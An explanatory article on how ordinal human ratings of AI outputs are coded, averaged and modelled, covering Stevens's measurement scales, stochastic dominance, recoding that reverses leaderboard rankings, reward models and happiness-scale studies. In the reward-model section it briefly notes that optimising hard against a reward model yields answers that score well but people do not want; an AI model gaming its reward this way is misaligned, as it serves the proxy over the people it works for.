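# Aggregating ordinal human ratings for AI training and evaluation: numeric coding and latent scoring

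## How do ordered human ratings become a single number?

People who build or study AI systems often collect human opinions of the systems' output, usually by showing a rater a request and an answer and offering a short list of ordered options such as "very poor", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". Statisticians call these ratings ordinal data. A rater who picks "good" places the answer above "fair" but doesn't specify how far above.

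Most uses of ratings need more than an order. A leaderboard (a public ranking of AI systems) needs one score per system, and a training process needs a quantity to increase. So someone assigns a number to each option on the rating scale and averages the numbers. The ordered options are called categories, the number assigned to a category is its code, and the average of the codes that an answer or a system receives is its coded mean.

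A rating therefore goes through three steps: a person chooses a category, someone assigns it a code, and someone combines that code with others. The first two steps are easy to confuse because a rater who clicks on a "4" seems to do both at once.

### From the rater's screen to a published figure

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied how similar different language models' answers are when a request has no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026). For one part of the study, the team took 50 requests with 15 responses each and had 25 people rate every response, for a total of 18,750 ratings. Raters judged how well each response served the user's goal on a labeled scale: 1 for extremely poor quality, 2 for low,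 3 for moderate, 4 for good with minor flaws and 5 for excellent.

Suppose one of these raters reads a metaphor and clicks on 4. She has chosen a category, and the digit is a label that could just as well be "D". The team codes her rating as a number when it treats her 4 as exactly as far above 3 as 3 is above 2, even though she didn't say the steps were equal.

The coding is easier to see when raters choose only among words. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) presents a benchmark for vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Nine experts reviewed automated scores between 0 and 10 and chose one of five worded options to show how far they agreed with each score. The researchers assigned each option an adjustment in points, with zero for "About right", then added it to the automated score and limited the result to between 0 and 10. The analysis correlates the 393 resulting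 "human scores" with the automated ones, although no expert gave a numerical score and different adjustments would have produced different human scores from the same answers.

In the last step, Jiang and colleagues averaged the 25 codes for each response. They then compared the resulting 750 means with scores from 56 language models, 6 reward models (explained below) and 4 "judges", which are language models instructed to rate answers. The plain language models' scores came from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. The correlations were modest, at about 0.36 for the language models, 0.33 for the reward models and 0.31 for the judges. The main text describes them as Pearson correlations, which use the distances between values, while the captions and tables label them Spearman correlations, which use only ranks. This discrepancy matters less for the codes than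 it may seem, because even though a Spearman correlation ignores the distances between the 750 means, the ranks of those means depend on the distances between the codes.

Their main finding about ratings is that models agree less with people on responses of similar quality. For GPT-4o as a judge of overall quality, the correlation fell from 0.434 on all 750 responses to 0.277 on the 598 that passed the strictest similarity filter. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because correlations shrink when one variable varies less. "Similar quality" here means a similar mean of the coded ratings, so a response that gets only 3s can count as similar to one that gets equal numbers of 1s and 5s. The team also measured how much raters disagreed, using Shannon entropy, which needs only the share of raters in each category and not the numeric codes.

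Besides averaging over raters, a study may average over criteria, so that an answer rated 5 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty gets the same score as an answer rated 3 on both. To score a whole system, researchers usually average again over its outputs. Each average requires a choice of weights and depends on the numeric codes assigned to the ratings.

### Nominal, ordinal and interval scales

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve what the numbers represent.

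On a nominal scale, numbers serve only as names, like those on football shirts. Any other numbers would work as well, provided different categories get different numbers, so the only meaningful summaries are counts and the most common category.

An ordinal scale also carries order, as in Stevens's example of mineral hardness. Any increasing function can be applied to the numbers, even one that stretches some gaps more than others, because the order stays the same. The case in the middle of the distribution stays in the middle, so medians and percentiles make sense.

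On an interval scale equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The permitted changes shrink to x′ = ax + b with a positive a, and means and standard deviations become legitimate. (Stevens added ratio scales such as length, which have a true zero and allow only multiplication.)

The rule behind the scheme is to use only statistics whose conclusions hold under every permitted change of numbers. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates this with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so no conclusion should depend on which is used. If every code x becomes ax + b, with a positive, then every coded mean m becomes am + b, and the order of the means stays the same. An order-preserving recoding keeps higher categories higher but may stretch or squeeze the gaps between neighbouring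 codes, so it can change the order of the means.

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) treats worded ratings as ordinal and points out that one could relabel a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5 as A to E, or as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing any information. An average of the labels therefore has no clear meaning.

Stevens was less strict than his reputation suggests. He wrote that taking means of ordinal data is strictly improper, but that it often leads to fruitful results and that banning it would probably serve no good purpose. He said the error grows as the true intervals become more unequal. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson later criticized his classification of scales in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. They complained that people who use it to decide which analyses to allow ignore both the early criticisms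 and decades of progress in data analysis. According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers still argue over sums of many related questions, but largely agree that a single question with ordered answers should not be analyzed with methods that assume equal intervals. The quality question in *Artificial Hivemind* is a single question of this kind.

Researchers often do not follow that agreement in practice. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from the 2024 CHI conference, the main venue for research on human-computer interaction. The papers contained 257 tests of ordinal data across several groups or factors. Researchers used analysis of variance, which compares means, for 71 of these tests. For another 60, they used a procedure that subtracts averages of the raw codes before ranking. Together, these make up just over half of the tests. There is no comparable count for AI, but Katoch, Selby and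 colleagues (2026) say in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data.

Numeric codes can also affect results when researchers choose methods meant for ordinal data. In *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026), the researchers converted exported ratings to codes from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree" and then chose tests they considered suitable for ordinal data, including the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Syiem and Velloso reject this test for strictly ordinal data because it starts by subtracting one code from another. The researchers' measure of agreement between raters weights each disagreement by the squared difference between the codes, so a 1 against a 3 counts four times as much as a 1 against a 2. They also reported Cohen's d, which expresses the size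 of a difference in means, and noted that it wrongly assumes interval data.

### From ratings to a training target

Ratings also shape AI systems directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into one number. Developers then adjust the main model so that its answers get higher numbers. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, optimising hard against it can lead to answers that score well but that people do not want, so the numbers it learns from deserve some care.

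Most reward models learn from pairwise preferences. A rater sees two answers to the same request and says which is better, and often by how much. Jiang and colleagues, who collected 12,500 such judgments alongside their ratings, offered five options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with "similar" in the middle. According to Lambert, developers commonly discard the degree for training and keep only which answer won. This avoids numeric codes but loses information about how much better the answer was. Katoch and colleagues note that a rater who can only choose the better answer cannot report that both are bad. Developers can also make pairs from ratings, for example by pairing the highest-rated answer to a request with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. This uses only the order of the ratings if each answer has a single rating, but when ratings are averaged,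 the numeric codes help determine which answer is highest.

To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores. If answers i and j have scores rᵢ and rⱼ, then

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. During training, the reward model scores both answers in a pair, and the loss is −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. The loss is about 0.31 if the preferred answer leads by one point and about 1.31 if it trails by one point. Training changes the model to reduce the average loss. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. The difference between two scores corresponds to how often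 people would choose one answer over the other, whereas the difference between a 3 and a 4 on a rating form has no such meaning until someone defines it.

### Two systems with nearly the same average

In an invented example, two AI systems, A and B, have each received 100 ratings on a five-category scale.

| Category | 1 (very poor) | 2 (poor) | 3 (fair) | 4 (good) | 5 (excellent) | Coded mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
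| System A | 2 | 10 | 56 | 30 | 2 | 3.20 |
| System B | 18 | 12 | 22 | 20 | 28 | 3.28 |

A is steady, with 86 of its 100 ratings in "fair" or "good" and only 4 in the two end categories. B is often excellent and often bad, with 46 of its ratings in the end categories. Someone who will read a single answer and cannot check it might well prefer A, while someone who can generate several answers and keep the best has good reason to prefer B.

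With the codes 1 to 5, A's coded mean is (2×1 + 10×2 + 56×3 + 30×4 + 2×5) / 100 = 3.20, and the same sum for B gives 3.28, so B would rank first on a leaderboard. With real data, a lead of 0.08 from 100 ratings each would mean little, because its standard error is about 0.16. This example treats the counts as the true proportions, which removes sampling error and isolates the effect of the codes.

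The median, which Stevens allows for ordinal data, is 3 for both systems, so it does not distinguish them. Codes of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 give means of 55 and 57, which is the same result in different units. The codes 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 from Syiem and Velloso's example give means of 9.76 and 16.64, making B's narrow lead much larger. Other codes that also preserve the order put A ahead.

When do the numeric codes assigned to rating categories, rather than the ratings themselves, decide which output or system wins? Latent-trait models avoid hand-picked codes by estimating an unobserved quality, along with the boundaries between categories, from the pattern of ratings. Does this remove the influence of the choice of codes, or only move the choice somewhere else?

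## When does changing the category numbers change the winner?

Codes affect a comparison only through the gaps between them. A rater who picks "good" on the five-category scale places the answer above three boundaries: "very poor"/"poor", "poor"/"fair" and "fair"/"good". The code for her rating is the lowest code plus the gaps at those three boundaries. A system's average is therefore the lowest code plus the sum of all the gaps, each multiplied by the share of the system's ratings above it.

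Let c₁ to c₅ be the codes, gₖ = cₖ₊₁ − cₖ the gap at boundary k, and Sₖ the share of a system's ratings above boundary k. Then

coded mean = c₁ + g₁S₁ + g₂S₂ + g₃S₃ + g₄S₄.

Both systems have the same c₁, so it drops out when B's mean is subtracted from A's:

mean(A) − mean(B) = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + g₃d₃ + g₄d₄,

where dₖ is A's share above boundary k minus B's. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, use the same identity for survey answers about happiness, written with the shares below each boundary. The gaps come from the analyst and the differences in shares come from the raters. For systems A and B, the shares are:

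| Boundary | A's share above | B's share above | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| very poor / poor | 0.98 | 0.82 | +0.16 |
| poor / fair | 0.88 | 0.70 | +0.18 |
| fair / good | 0.32 | 0.48 | −0.16 |
| good / excellent | 0.02 | 0.28 | −0.26 |

The codes 1 to 5 make every gap equal to 1, so the difference between the means is the sum of the last column, −0.08. A leads at the two lower boundaries because it gives fewer bad answers, and B leads at the two upper ones because it gives more good answers. B has the higher mean only because equal gaps weight all four boundaries equally.

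The identity also helps interpret published averages. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) compares 19 models by their mean ratings on a five-point scale, and the lowest mean from human raters is 1.15. With codes 1 to 5, the mean minus 1 equals the sum of the four shares, so these sum to 0.15 and at least 85% of that model's ratings must be 1s. A mean near the middle of the scale, like A's or B's, constrains the distribution of ratings much less.

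### When no recoding can change the order

If A had at least as large a share as B above every boundary, and a larger share above at least one, A would have the higher mean under any order-preserving codes. Such codes keep every gap positive, so no term in the sum could be negative and at least one would be positive. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) notes that writers usually credit it to Lehmann in 1955, although Mann and Whitney had already used it in 1947.

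If the cumulative distributions cross, A has the larger share of ratings above some category boundaries and B has the larger share above others. An analyst can give A the higher mean by making the gap between category numbers large enough at a boundary where A leads, or give B the higher mean by doing the same where B leads. Kaiser and Vendrik prove that relabelling cannot reverse a difference in means if and only if the differences in cumulative shares all have the same sign.

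They also describe a way to find codes at which the two means tie. The upper two gaps, where B leads, stay at 1, and the lower two, where A leads, share one adjustable value. A's leads add up to 0.34 and B's to 0.42, so the means tie when each lower gap is 0.42/0.34, or about 1.24. Slightly larger lower gaps put A ahead. For example, the codes 1, 2.3, 3.6, 4.6 and 5.6 give A a mean of 3.76 and B a mean of 3.74.

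Schroeder and Yitzhaki (2015), in *Revisiting the evidence for a cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, had derived a similar condition for an unobserved, continuous level of well-being. Kaiser and Vendrik argue that this condition is stricter than necessary, because dominance across the response categories is enough to fix the order of the coded means. Anyone with the category counts can check for this dominance.

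The theoretical survey *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009) applies the same test as Stevens's scheme and calls the comparison of two arithmetic means on an ordinal scale meaningless. This is right in general but too strong when one system dominates the other, because "A has the higher mean" then stays true under every order-preserving recoding.

Recoding is most likely to reverse the order of two systems when their means are similar but their spreads differ. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* discusses an example from Roberts in which recoding reverses the order of the means of two groups, one with a standard deviation of 0 and the other with 2.08. The order would more likely have stayed the same if the spreads had been closer. A and B also differ in spread, with standard deviations of 0.72 and 1.44 under codes 1 to 5.

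Kaiser and Vendrik give an example from American surveys that asked people between 1973 and 2006 whether they were "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". As national income per head rose, a larger share of people answered at least "pretty happy", but a smaller share answered "very happy". With codes 1, 2 and 3, mean happiness falls slightly as income rises. It rises instead if the gap between the first two codes is more than 2.11 times the gap between the last two. However, neither the fall under equal gaps nor the rise under any recoding is statistically significant. Even in the limiting case where "pretty happy" and "very happy" get the same code, the p-value for the rise is 0.13. So recoding can reverse a small difference without providing good evidence for the opposite conclusion, and the same caution applies to narrow leads on a leaderboard.

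### Lowering the code for the worst answers

A simpler change also reverses the order of A and B. Coding "very poor" as 0 instead of 1, with the other codes unchanged, doubles the bottom gap. A's mean minus B's becomes 2 × 0.16 + 0.18 − 0.16 − 0.26 = +0.08, with A at 3.18 and B at 3.10. A's mean falls by 0.02 because 2 of its 100 ratings are "very poor", while B's falls by 0.18 because it has 18 such ratings.

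Whether 0 is a sensible code depends on what the bottom category means and what the average is for. If "very poor" means dull and badly organised, it may be hardly worse than "poor", since a user would throw away both answers. This is a reason to shrink the gap between the two codes, and halving the original gap would increase B's lead from 0.08 to 0.16. But if the rating form defines the bottom category as "harmful", such as an answer that gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, the step up to "poor" plausibly matters more than the step from "good" to "excellent". An analyst would then have good reason to use 0, or a much lower number.

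For some uses, no code for an offensive output is low enough to reflect a company's preferences. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, discuss systems that produce offensive text. Suppose a company prefers system X to system Y, and neither ever produces such text. If the same proportion of a third system's offensive outputs is mixed into both, the company may find both mixtures unusable and no longer care which it gets. Averages can't represent this loss of preference, because X's average stays above Y's whatever the code for an offensive output. A company with such preferences would do better to set a maximum share of harmful outputs and compare only the systems that stay below it.

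### Codes chosen for a reason

In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, Moffat (2022) defends unevenly spaced codes. Ferrante and colleagues had argued that measures for evaluating search engines should have evenly spaced values. Moffat replies that an interval scale doesn't require this, because the differences in what is being measured may themselves be uneven.

One of Moffat's examples is a university that pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the gaps between the salaries are unequal, but the average salary is meaningful because the university actually pays these amounts. Moffat adds that measuring how useful the income is to the professors would require different numbers, since a $50 rise for the lowest rank might bring as much benefit as a $100 rise for the next. The right codes therefore depend on what is being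 measured as well as on the categories.

His example of conference reviewing is closer to the rating of AI outputs. Referees choose from six grades, which the organisers code as −3 for strong reject, −2 for reject, −1 for weak reject, +1 for weak accept, +2 for accept and +3 for strong accept. The gap between weak reject and weak accept is twice as large as the others. Take two invented papers with four referees each:

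| Paper | Referees' grades | Mean with codes 1 to 6 | Mean with Moffat's codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | four weak accepts | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Q | two weak rejects, one accept, one strong accept | 4.25 | 0.75 |

Q ranks higher when the gaps between categories are equal, but P ranks higher under Moffat's codes, which double the middle gap. All of P's referees are on the "accept" side of that gap, compared with half of Q's, so widening it helps P. Doubling the gap makes sense if the organisers care most about whether a referee wants the paper accepted.

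Moffat accepts that different codes may lead a conference to accept different papers. He considers the average defensible if the organisers choose the codes before they see the results and can argue for the principles behind them. That rule stops people from picking codes to get the winner they want, but two groups of organisers could follow it in good faith and still accept different papers. The rule is also harder to apply to AI ratings than to salaries, because nobody pays a fixed price for a "good" answer. A developer could base the codes on something comparable, such as the time an editor needs to repair answers in each category. In his examples, Moffat also codes four grades of document relevance as 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, so equal gaps are not the default in every field that uses ordered categories.

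### Summaries that need no codes

Analysts can avoid choosing codes by reporting something other than a mean, though this may only replace one choice with another. Moffat calls the median a blunt tool when there are few categories. With five categories, very different systems will often have the same median, as A and B do with a median of 3.

Shares above a cut-off are more informative. B has more ratings of 4 or 5 than A (48% against 32%) but also more ratings of 1 (18% against 2%), so which system looks better depends on the cut-off. Each share is the same under any codes that preserve the order of the categories, but the analyst still has to pick a cut-off. Ranking systems by the share rated 4 or 5 is the same as ranking them by a coded mean with the codes 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which put all the weight on the boundary between 3 and 4. An analyst who picks the cut-off after seeing the data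 has as much freedom as one who picks the codes.

Reporting several summaries together is safer. *PersonaFactory* (2026), which evaluates rewritten user prompts in several languages, reports the mean, standard deviation, median and share of ratings of 1 or 2. That share is 12% for A and 30% for B, so including it would show readers that B has more bad answers despite its slightly higher mean.

Another option is to draw one rating at random from each system, independently, and ask which is higher. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) points out that the probability of one exceeding the other stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation. B's rating is higher 44% of the time, A's 36%, and they tie 20% of the time. This favours B without any numeric codes. But it counts a win by one category the same as a win by four, so it ignores how bad B's worst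 answers are. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky raise the same objection to pairwise comparisons. People may prefer one system's output more than half the time and still prefer the other system, because the first occasionally fails catastrophically.

A stricter analyst could declare a winner only when one system dominates, and otherwise report that the order depends on the codes. A and B would fall into the second group, which is appropriate if nobody has a reason to prefer particular codes. This rule leaves many pairs unranked. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) compares machine-learning classifiers on several quality measures and finds much less structure in the ranking when it treats every measure as purely ordinal. The distances between values on those measures were meaningful, so ignoring them discarded information. Ratings in words may contain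 less information about distance, so treating them as ordinal may discard less.

### Standardising each rater's scores

Analysts concerned about how people use a rating scale often standardise each rater's scores by subtracting her mean and dividing by her standard deviation. This can help when one rater is harsher than another or spreads her ratings more widely, but it does not correct for unequal gaps between categories.

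Standardising multiplies all the gaps between a rater's category codes by the same number, so their relative sizes stay the same. Suppose one person had given all 200 ratings of A and B. With codes 1 to 5, her mean would be 3.24 and her standard deviation 1.14, so the codes would become −1.96, −1.09, −0.21, 0.67 and 1.54. The gaps would still be equal, at about 0.88 each, and B would still lead. If the analyst had coded the bottom category as 0 instead of 1, A would have led both before and after standardising. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make the same point about a three-point scale. If a rater feels that the jump from 1 to 2 is larger than the jump from 2 to 3, standardising does not recover the difference.

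With several raters, standardising can change the winner because it changes how much influence each person has. It doesn't change the relative gaps within each person's scale, which the analyst chose. If raters see different outputs, a rater who happened to get the worst answers will have a low mean, and subtracting it removes a real difference in quality along with any harshness. Models that estimate each rater's severity separately try to avoid this.

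### Rounding, and comparisons between people

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use utility theory to criticize averaged ratings. They treat an AI system as a lottery over possible texts. A rater's number then estimates a text's utility to her, or how much she values it, and the average estimates the system's expected utility. Calculating expected utility requires meaningful differences between ratings, but ordinal ratings only give an order. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey by Amidei and colleagues, in which 31 of 38 papers using ordinal scales treated the intervals as equal and only one justified doing so. They think it is impossible to verify that a rater perceives the intervals as equal. Kaiser and Vendrik, however, argue that people probably use response scales in a roughly linear way.

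Even if the gaps are equal, averages can still mislead because of rounding. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume a rater whose utilities run from 0 to 5 and who rounds each one up to get her rating. A text worth 2.1 and a text worth 3.0 both get a 3. If r is the amount added by rounding up, then

mean rating = mean utility + mean r.

It follows directly (Proposition 1) that mean ratings, compared with mean utilities, favor the system with the larger average r. By Proposition 2, if X has the higher mean utility, Y still gets the higher mean rating whenever Y's advantage in average r exceeds X's advantage in mean utility. Since r is always less than 1, this reversal can happen only when the systems' mean utilities differ by less than one point, which is common when a new system is a small improvement on an old one.

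For example, suppose that every text from X is worth 3.0 to a rater, while half of Y's texts are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1. X's mean utility is 3.0 and Y's is 2.6. The rater gives a 3 to the texts worth 2.1 or 3.0 and a 4 to those worth 3.1, so X's mean rating is 3 and Y's is 3.5. Y's ratings dominate X's, so every order-preserving recoding puts Y ahead, even though the rater gets more value from X. No single number for category 3 can be right for both systems, because the texts in it are worth 3.0 when they come from X and 2.1 when they come from Y.

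Dominance therefore settles the order of the coded means but not necessarily the order of the underlying quality. Economists have made the same point about happiness surveys. In an example published by the World Economic Forum (2014), two groups have equally many "not too happy" members, but Group A has more "very happy" ones, so its answers dominate. Yet a model that assumes happiness is normally distributed within each group estimates a lower average for Group A, because it also estimates a larger spread and therefore more extreme unhappiness at the bottom. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that real data are unlikely ever to meet the conditions for ranking average happiness without such distributional assumptions.

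Averaging over people adds a further problem, because giving raters the same scale does not make their numbers comparable. On a scale from 0 to 100, one rater may keep all her scores between 0 and 10 while another keeps his between 90 and 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on a result by Boutilier, under which averaging utilities across people works if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and assigns them the same two values. Researchers can approximate this in machine translation by showing every rater a correct and an incorrect translation, but in story writing there is no single best story to show.

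The paper recommends continuous scales, together with best and worst reference examples where these exist. A continuous scale reduces rounding, but it may not solve the problem of unequal gaps, because a rater who moves a slider from 20 to 30 may not mean the same improvement as when she moves it from 80 to 90.

For open-ended tasks, they propose asking raters to compare whole systems. A rater reads several outputs from each of two systems and estimates the percentage chance that one is the better writer. In 2022 they tested this with 90 crowdworkers, who judged stories by human writers and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They expected raters to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, to prefer the human writers to the smallest model, and to have no preference between the human writers and the largest. Their method produced all five expected results,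 while average ratings on a five-point scale produced two. But the average ratings did rank the four models in the expected order, and they missed two of the three expected preferences between neighbouring sizes only because the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment also compared whole protocols, in which raters answered different questions about different objects. It did not try other codes for the same ratings, so it cannot show how much the codes contributed to the average ratings' missed results.

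## How unequal must the spacing be before a result changes?

When two distributions cross, some order-preserving recoding reverses the order of the coded means, but the reversal matters much more if plausible codes can produce it. Codes of 1, 2.1, 3.2, 4.1 and 5 are so close to the usual ones that they are hard to object to. Codes of 1, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 5 make all ratings below "excellent" practically the same. If only codes that extreme can change the winner, most people would trust the result. *A Happy Probability* (2024), an Oxford working paper on measuring feelings, argues similarly that researchers should ask how close a survey scale comes to having equal intervals, not just whether it has them.

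### Measuring the distance from equal gaps

The ratio of the largest gap to the smallest is a simple measure of how unequal the spacing is. At any given ratio, widening both lower gaps equally helps A most, so the 1.24 found earlier is the smallest ratio at which A and B tie. For any two systems, the smallest ratio that produces a tie is the sum of the leads of the system that wins under equal gaps, divided by the sum of the other system's leads.

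Changing only the bottom gap has less effect. A's leads at the two lower boundaries are 0.16 and 0.18, and B's leads at the two upper ones add up to 0.42, so A and B tie when the bottom gap g satisfies 0.16g + 0.18 = 0.42, which gives g = 1.5. This is the same as coding "very poor" as 0.5 instead of 1, so the 0 in the earlier example was more than low enough to put A ahead.

The ratio depends only on the largest and smallest gaps. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) propose a measure that uses every gap, which they call the cost of a recoding. It is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the largest standard deviation they could have with the same total. The cost is 0 when all gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap spans the whole range. Codes with a cost of 0.1 are as uneven as a weighted average that gives 10% weight to single-gap codes and 90% to equally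 spaced codes.

Kaiser and Lepinteur set five requirements for a measure of how unequal the spacing is. For example, an uneven gap should count the same wherever it lies on the scale, and moving width from a small gap to a large one should always raise the measured inequality. Several formulas meet all five requirements. Kaiser and Lepinteur prefer the standard deviation, partly because it leads to a simple solution, and they got similar results with two alternatives.

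The least unequal codes that remove B's lead are the solution to a constrained optimisation problem. Keep the total range at 4, as with codes 1 to 5, and let dₖ again be A's share above boundary k minus B's. Then

minimise Σ(gₖ − 1)², subject to Σgₖ = 4, Σgₖdₖ = 0 and every gₖ > 0.

The first constraint fixes the range, the second makes the means tie, and the third preserves the order of the categories. Widening a gap helps A most where A's lead is largest. The solution therefore changes each gap in proportion to the difference between dₖ and the average of the four values, d̄:

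gₖ = 1 + t(dₖ − d̄), where t = −Σdₖ / Σ(dₖ − d̄)².

For A and B, d̄ is −0.02 and t is 0.08/0.1496, or about 0.53. The gaps are 1.10, 1.11, 0.93 and 0.87, which gives the codes 1, 2.10, 3.20, 4.13 and 5. These codes have a cost of only 0.06 and give both systems a mean of 3.36. A slightly larger t puts A ahead.

By contrast, a third invented system, C, has a lead over A that is hard to reverse. C has also received 100 ratings: 4 "very poor", 6 "poor", 30 "fair", 45 "good" and 15 "excellent". Its mean with codes 1 to 5 is 3.61, against 3.20 for A. The distributions cross, because C has 4 ratings of "very poor" and A has 2. The share of ratings above the bottom boundary is therefore 0.02 higher for A, but the shares above the other three boundaries are higher for C, by 0.02, 0.28 and 0.13.

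A recoding that puts A ahead of C must exist, but it has to be drastic. The formula above would give a negative gap between "fair" and "good", which would break the order of the categories, so the optimisation pushes that gap towards zero. The resulting codes are close to 1, 3.24, 4.91, 4.91 and 5. Anyone who uses them must believe that a good answer is no better than a fair one, and that an excellent answer is hardly better than either.

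| Comparison | Change that makes the means tie | Largest gap ÷ smallest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | least unequal codes | 1.27 | 0.06 |
| A and B | widen the two lower gaps equally | 1.24 | 0.06 |
| A and B | widen only the bottom gap | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| A and C | least unequal codes | no upper limit | 0.56 |
| A and C | widen only the bottom gap | 21.5 | 0.84 |

Requiring dominance would leave both comparisons undecided. Measuring how unequal the spacing must be to change each result distinguishes a lead that depends on almost exactly equal gaps from one that holds under nearly any codes a reasonable person would choose.

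### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have studied this problem most closely in surveys of happiness and life satisfaction. An older defence of equal codes was that linear regression, which uses the codes as numbers, gives much the same results as regression models designed for ordered answers. Schroeder and Yitzhaki tested this defence on one of the data sets used to support it, a survey of West German workers from 1992 to 1997. Their working paper became *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables* (2017).

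With equally spaced codes on the survey's scale from 0 to 10, workers with higher household incomes were more satisfied, and workers with more children were slightly less so. When Schroeder and Yitzhaki chose codes that put the low levels of satisfaction closer together, both relationships changed sign in the linear regressions. The sign for income did not change in models that compared each person only with themselves in other years, though they warn that such models offer no general protection against sign changes.

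They also reject the argument from agreement between methods. The usual models for ordered answers assume that the distributions of two groups never cross, so the models can show a clear difference even when the distributions in the data do cross. In surveys from 2005 to 2012, such a model showed a significant difference in satisfaction between people of German and non-German origin in five of the eight years, but the actual distributions crossed in three of those five.

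Schroeder and Yitzhaki compared German and non-German residents' satisfaction in seven areas of life over six years and found crossings in 24 of 42 comparisons. When they compared men and women, they found crossings in 41 of 42. But sampling error alone will often make two nearly identical distributions cross, so these counts measure how often a reversal is possible, not how much recoding it would take.

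Bond and Lang do measure this, in the empirical appendix to their 2019 paper, which re-examines nine well-known findings about happiness. They first assume that happiness follows a normal distribution within each group, and estimate each group's mean μ and standard deviation σ. They then stretch one end of the happiness scale by an amount c, which turns the normal distribution into a skewed one called log-normal. Two groups tie when

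c = |2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)|.

A result is therefore easy to reverse when the means differ little and the spreads differ a lot, as with A and B. For each of the nine findings, Bond and Lang found a transformation that reverses it.

One of the nine is the American puzzle from the previous section, in which average happiness falls slightly as national income rises. Stretching the unhappy end with c at 0.68 was enough to remove the negative relationship, but a positive relationship significant at the 5% level required a c of 2.25. Kaiser and Vendrik found no significant positive relationship when they changed only the codes of the three answers. Bond and Lang's transformations can produce one because they also change the distances between people who gave the same answer. We can't tell from survey answers alone whether those distances are realistic.

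### How evenly do people space the answers?

Bond and Lang's conclusion is hard to dispute if all order-preserving codes are equally good. Kaiser and Lepinteur reply that some codes are more plausible than others, and that studying how people use the scale can show which ones.

In April 2026 the researchers asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Each person then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers had been in their mind. The sliders started in random positions so as not to suggest equal gaps. The researchers' preferred estimate of the average cost is 0.174, and their adjustments put it between about 0.15 and 0.20. About 36% of the participants who passed the checks wanted equal gaps, and very few had costs above 0.5.

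One objection is that the slider task needs the assumption it is supposed to test. A distance on the screen represents a distance in feeling only if people use the line evenly. Another is that careless placement of the sliders makes equal gaps look unequal. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore compare the result with other methods:

- They told some people, chosen at random, to treat the scale as having equal steps, and compared their answers with everyone else's. This gave a cost of 0.12.
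- They asked people to rate their own height and weight from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the actual figures. Height gave costs of about 0.14, while weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another.
- In a separate British survey by Correa Mackliff, people stated the size of each gap directly. The average cost was 0.12.

These methods have different weaknesses, so their similar results make it more likely that people space the numbers from 0 to 10 roughly, though not exactly, equally. For example, comparing people's ratings of their own height with their measured height doesn't depend on their using a slider evenly, but the result applies to satisfaction only if people use the height and satisfaction scales in the same way.

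Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals and applied the measure to their 28,522 estimates of how satisfaction varies with things like income, marriage or unemployment. For about 60% of the estimates, some recoding could reverse the sign. The share fell to about 25% when they allowed only recodings that scored 0.20 or less on the measure.

Even 25% overstates the risk to the papers' conclusions, because 81% of the estimates are for background variables whose results the papers never printed. The share is lower among the estimates the papers discuss, and hardly any of those significant at the 5% level could change sign at a cost below 0.20.

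Statistical significance is less robust to recoding. Of the discussed estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, about 85% lost significance under some recoding with a cost between 0.15 and 0.20. Of those with p-values below 0.001, 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under every order-preserving recoding.

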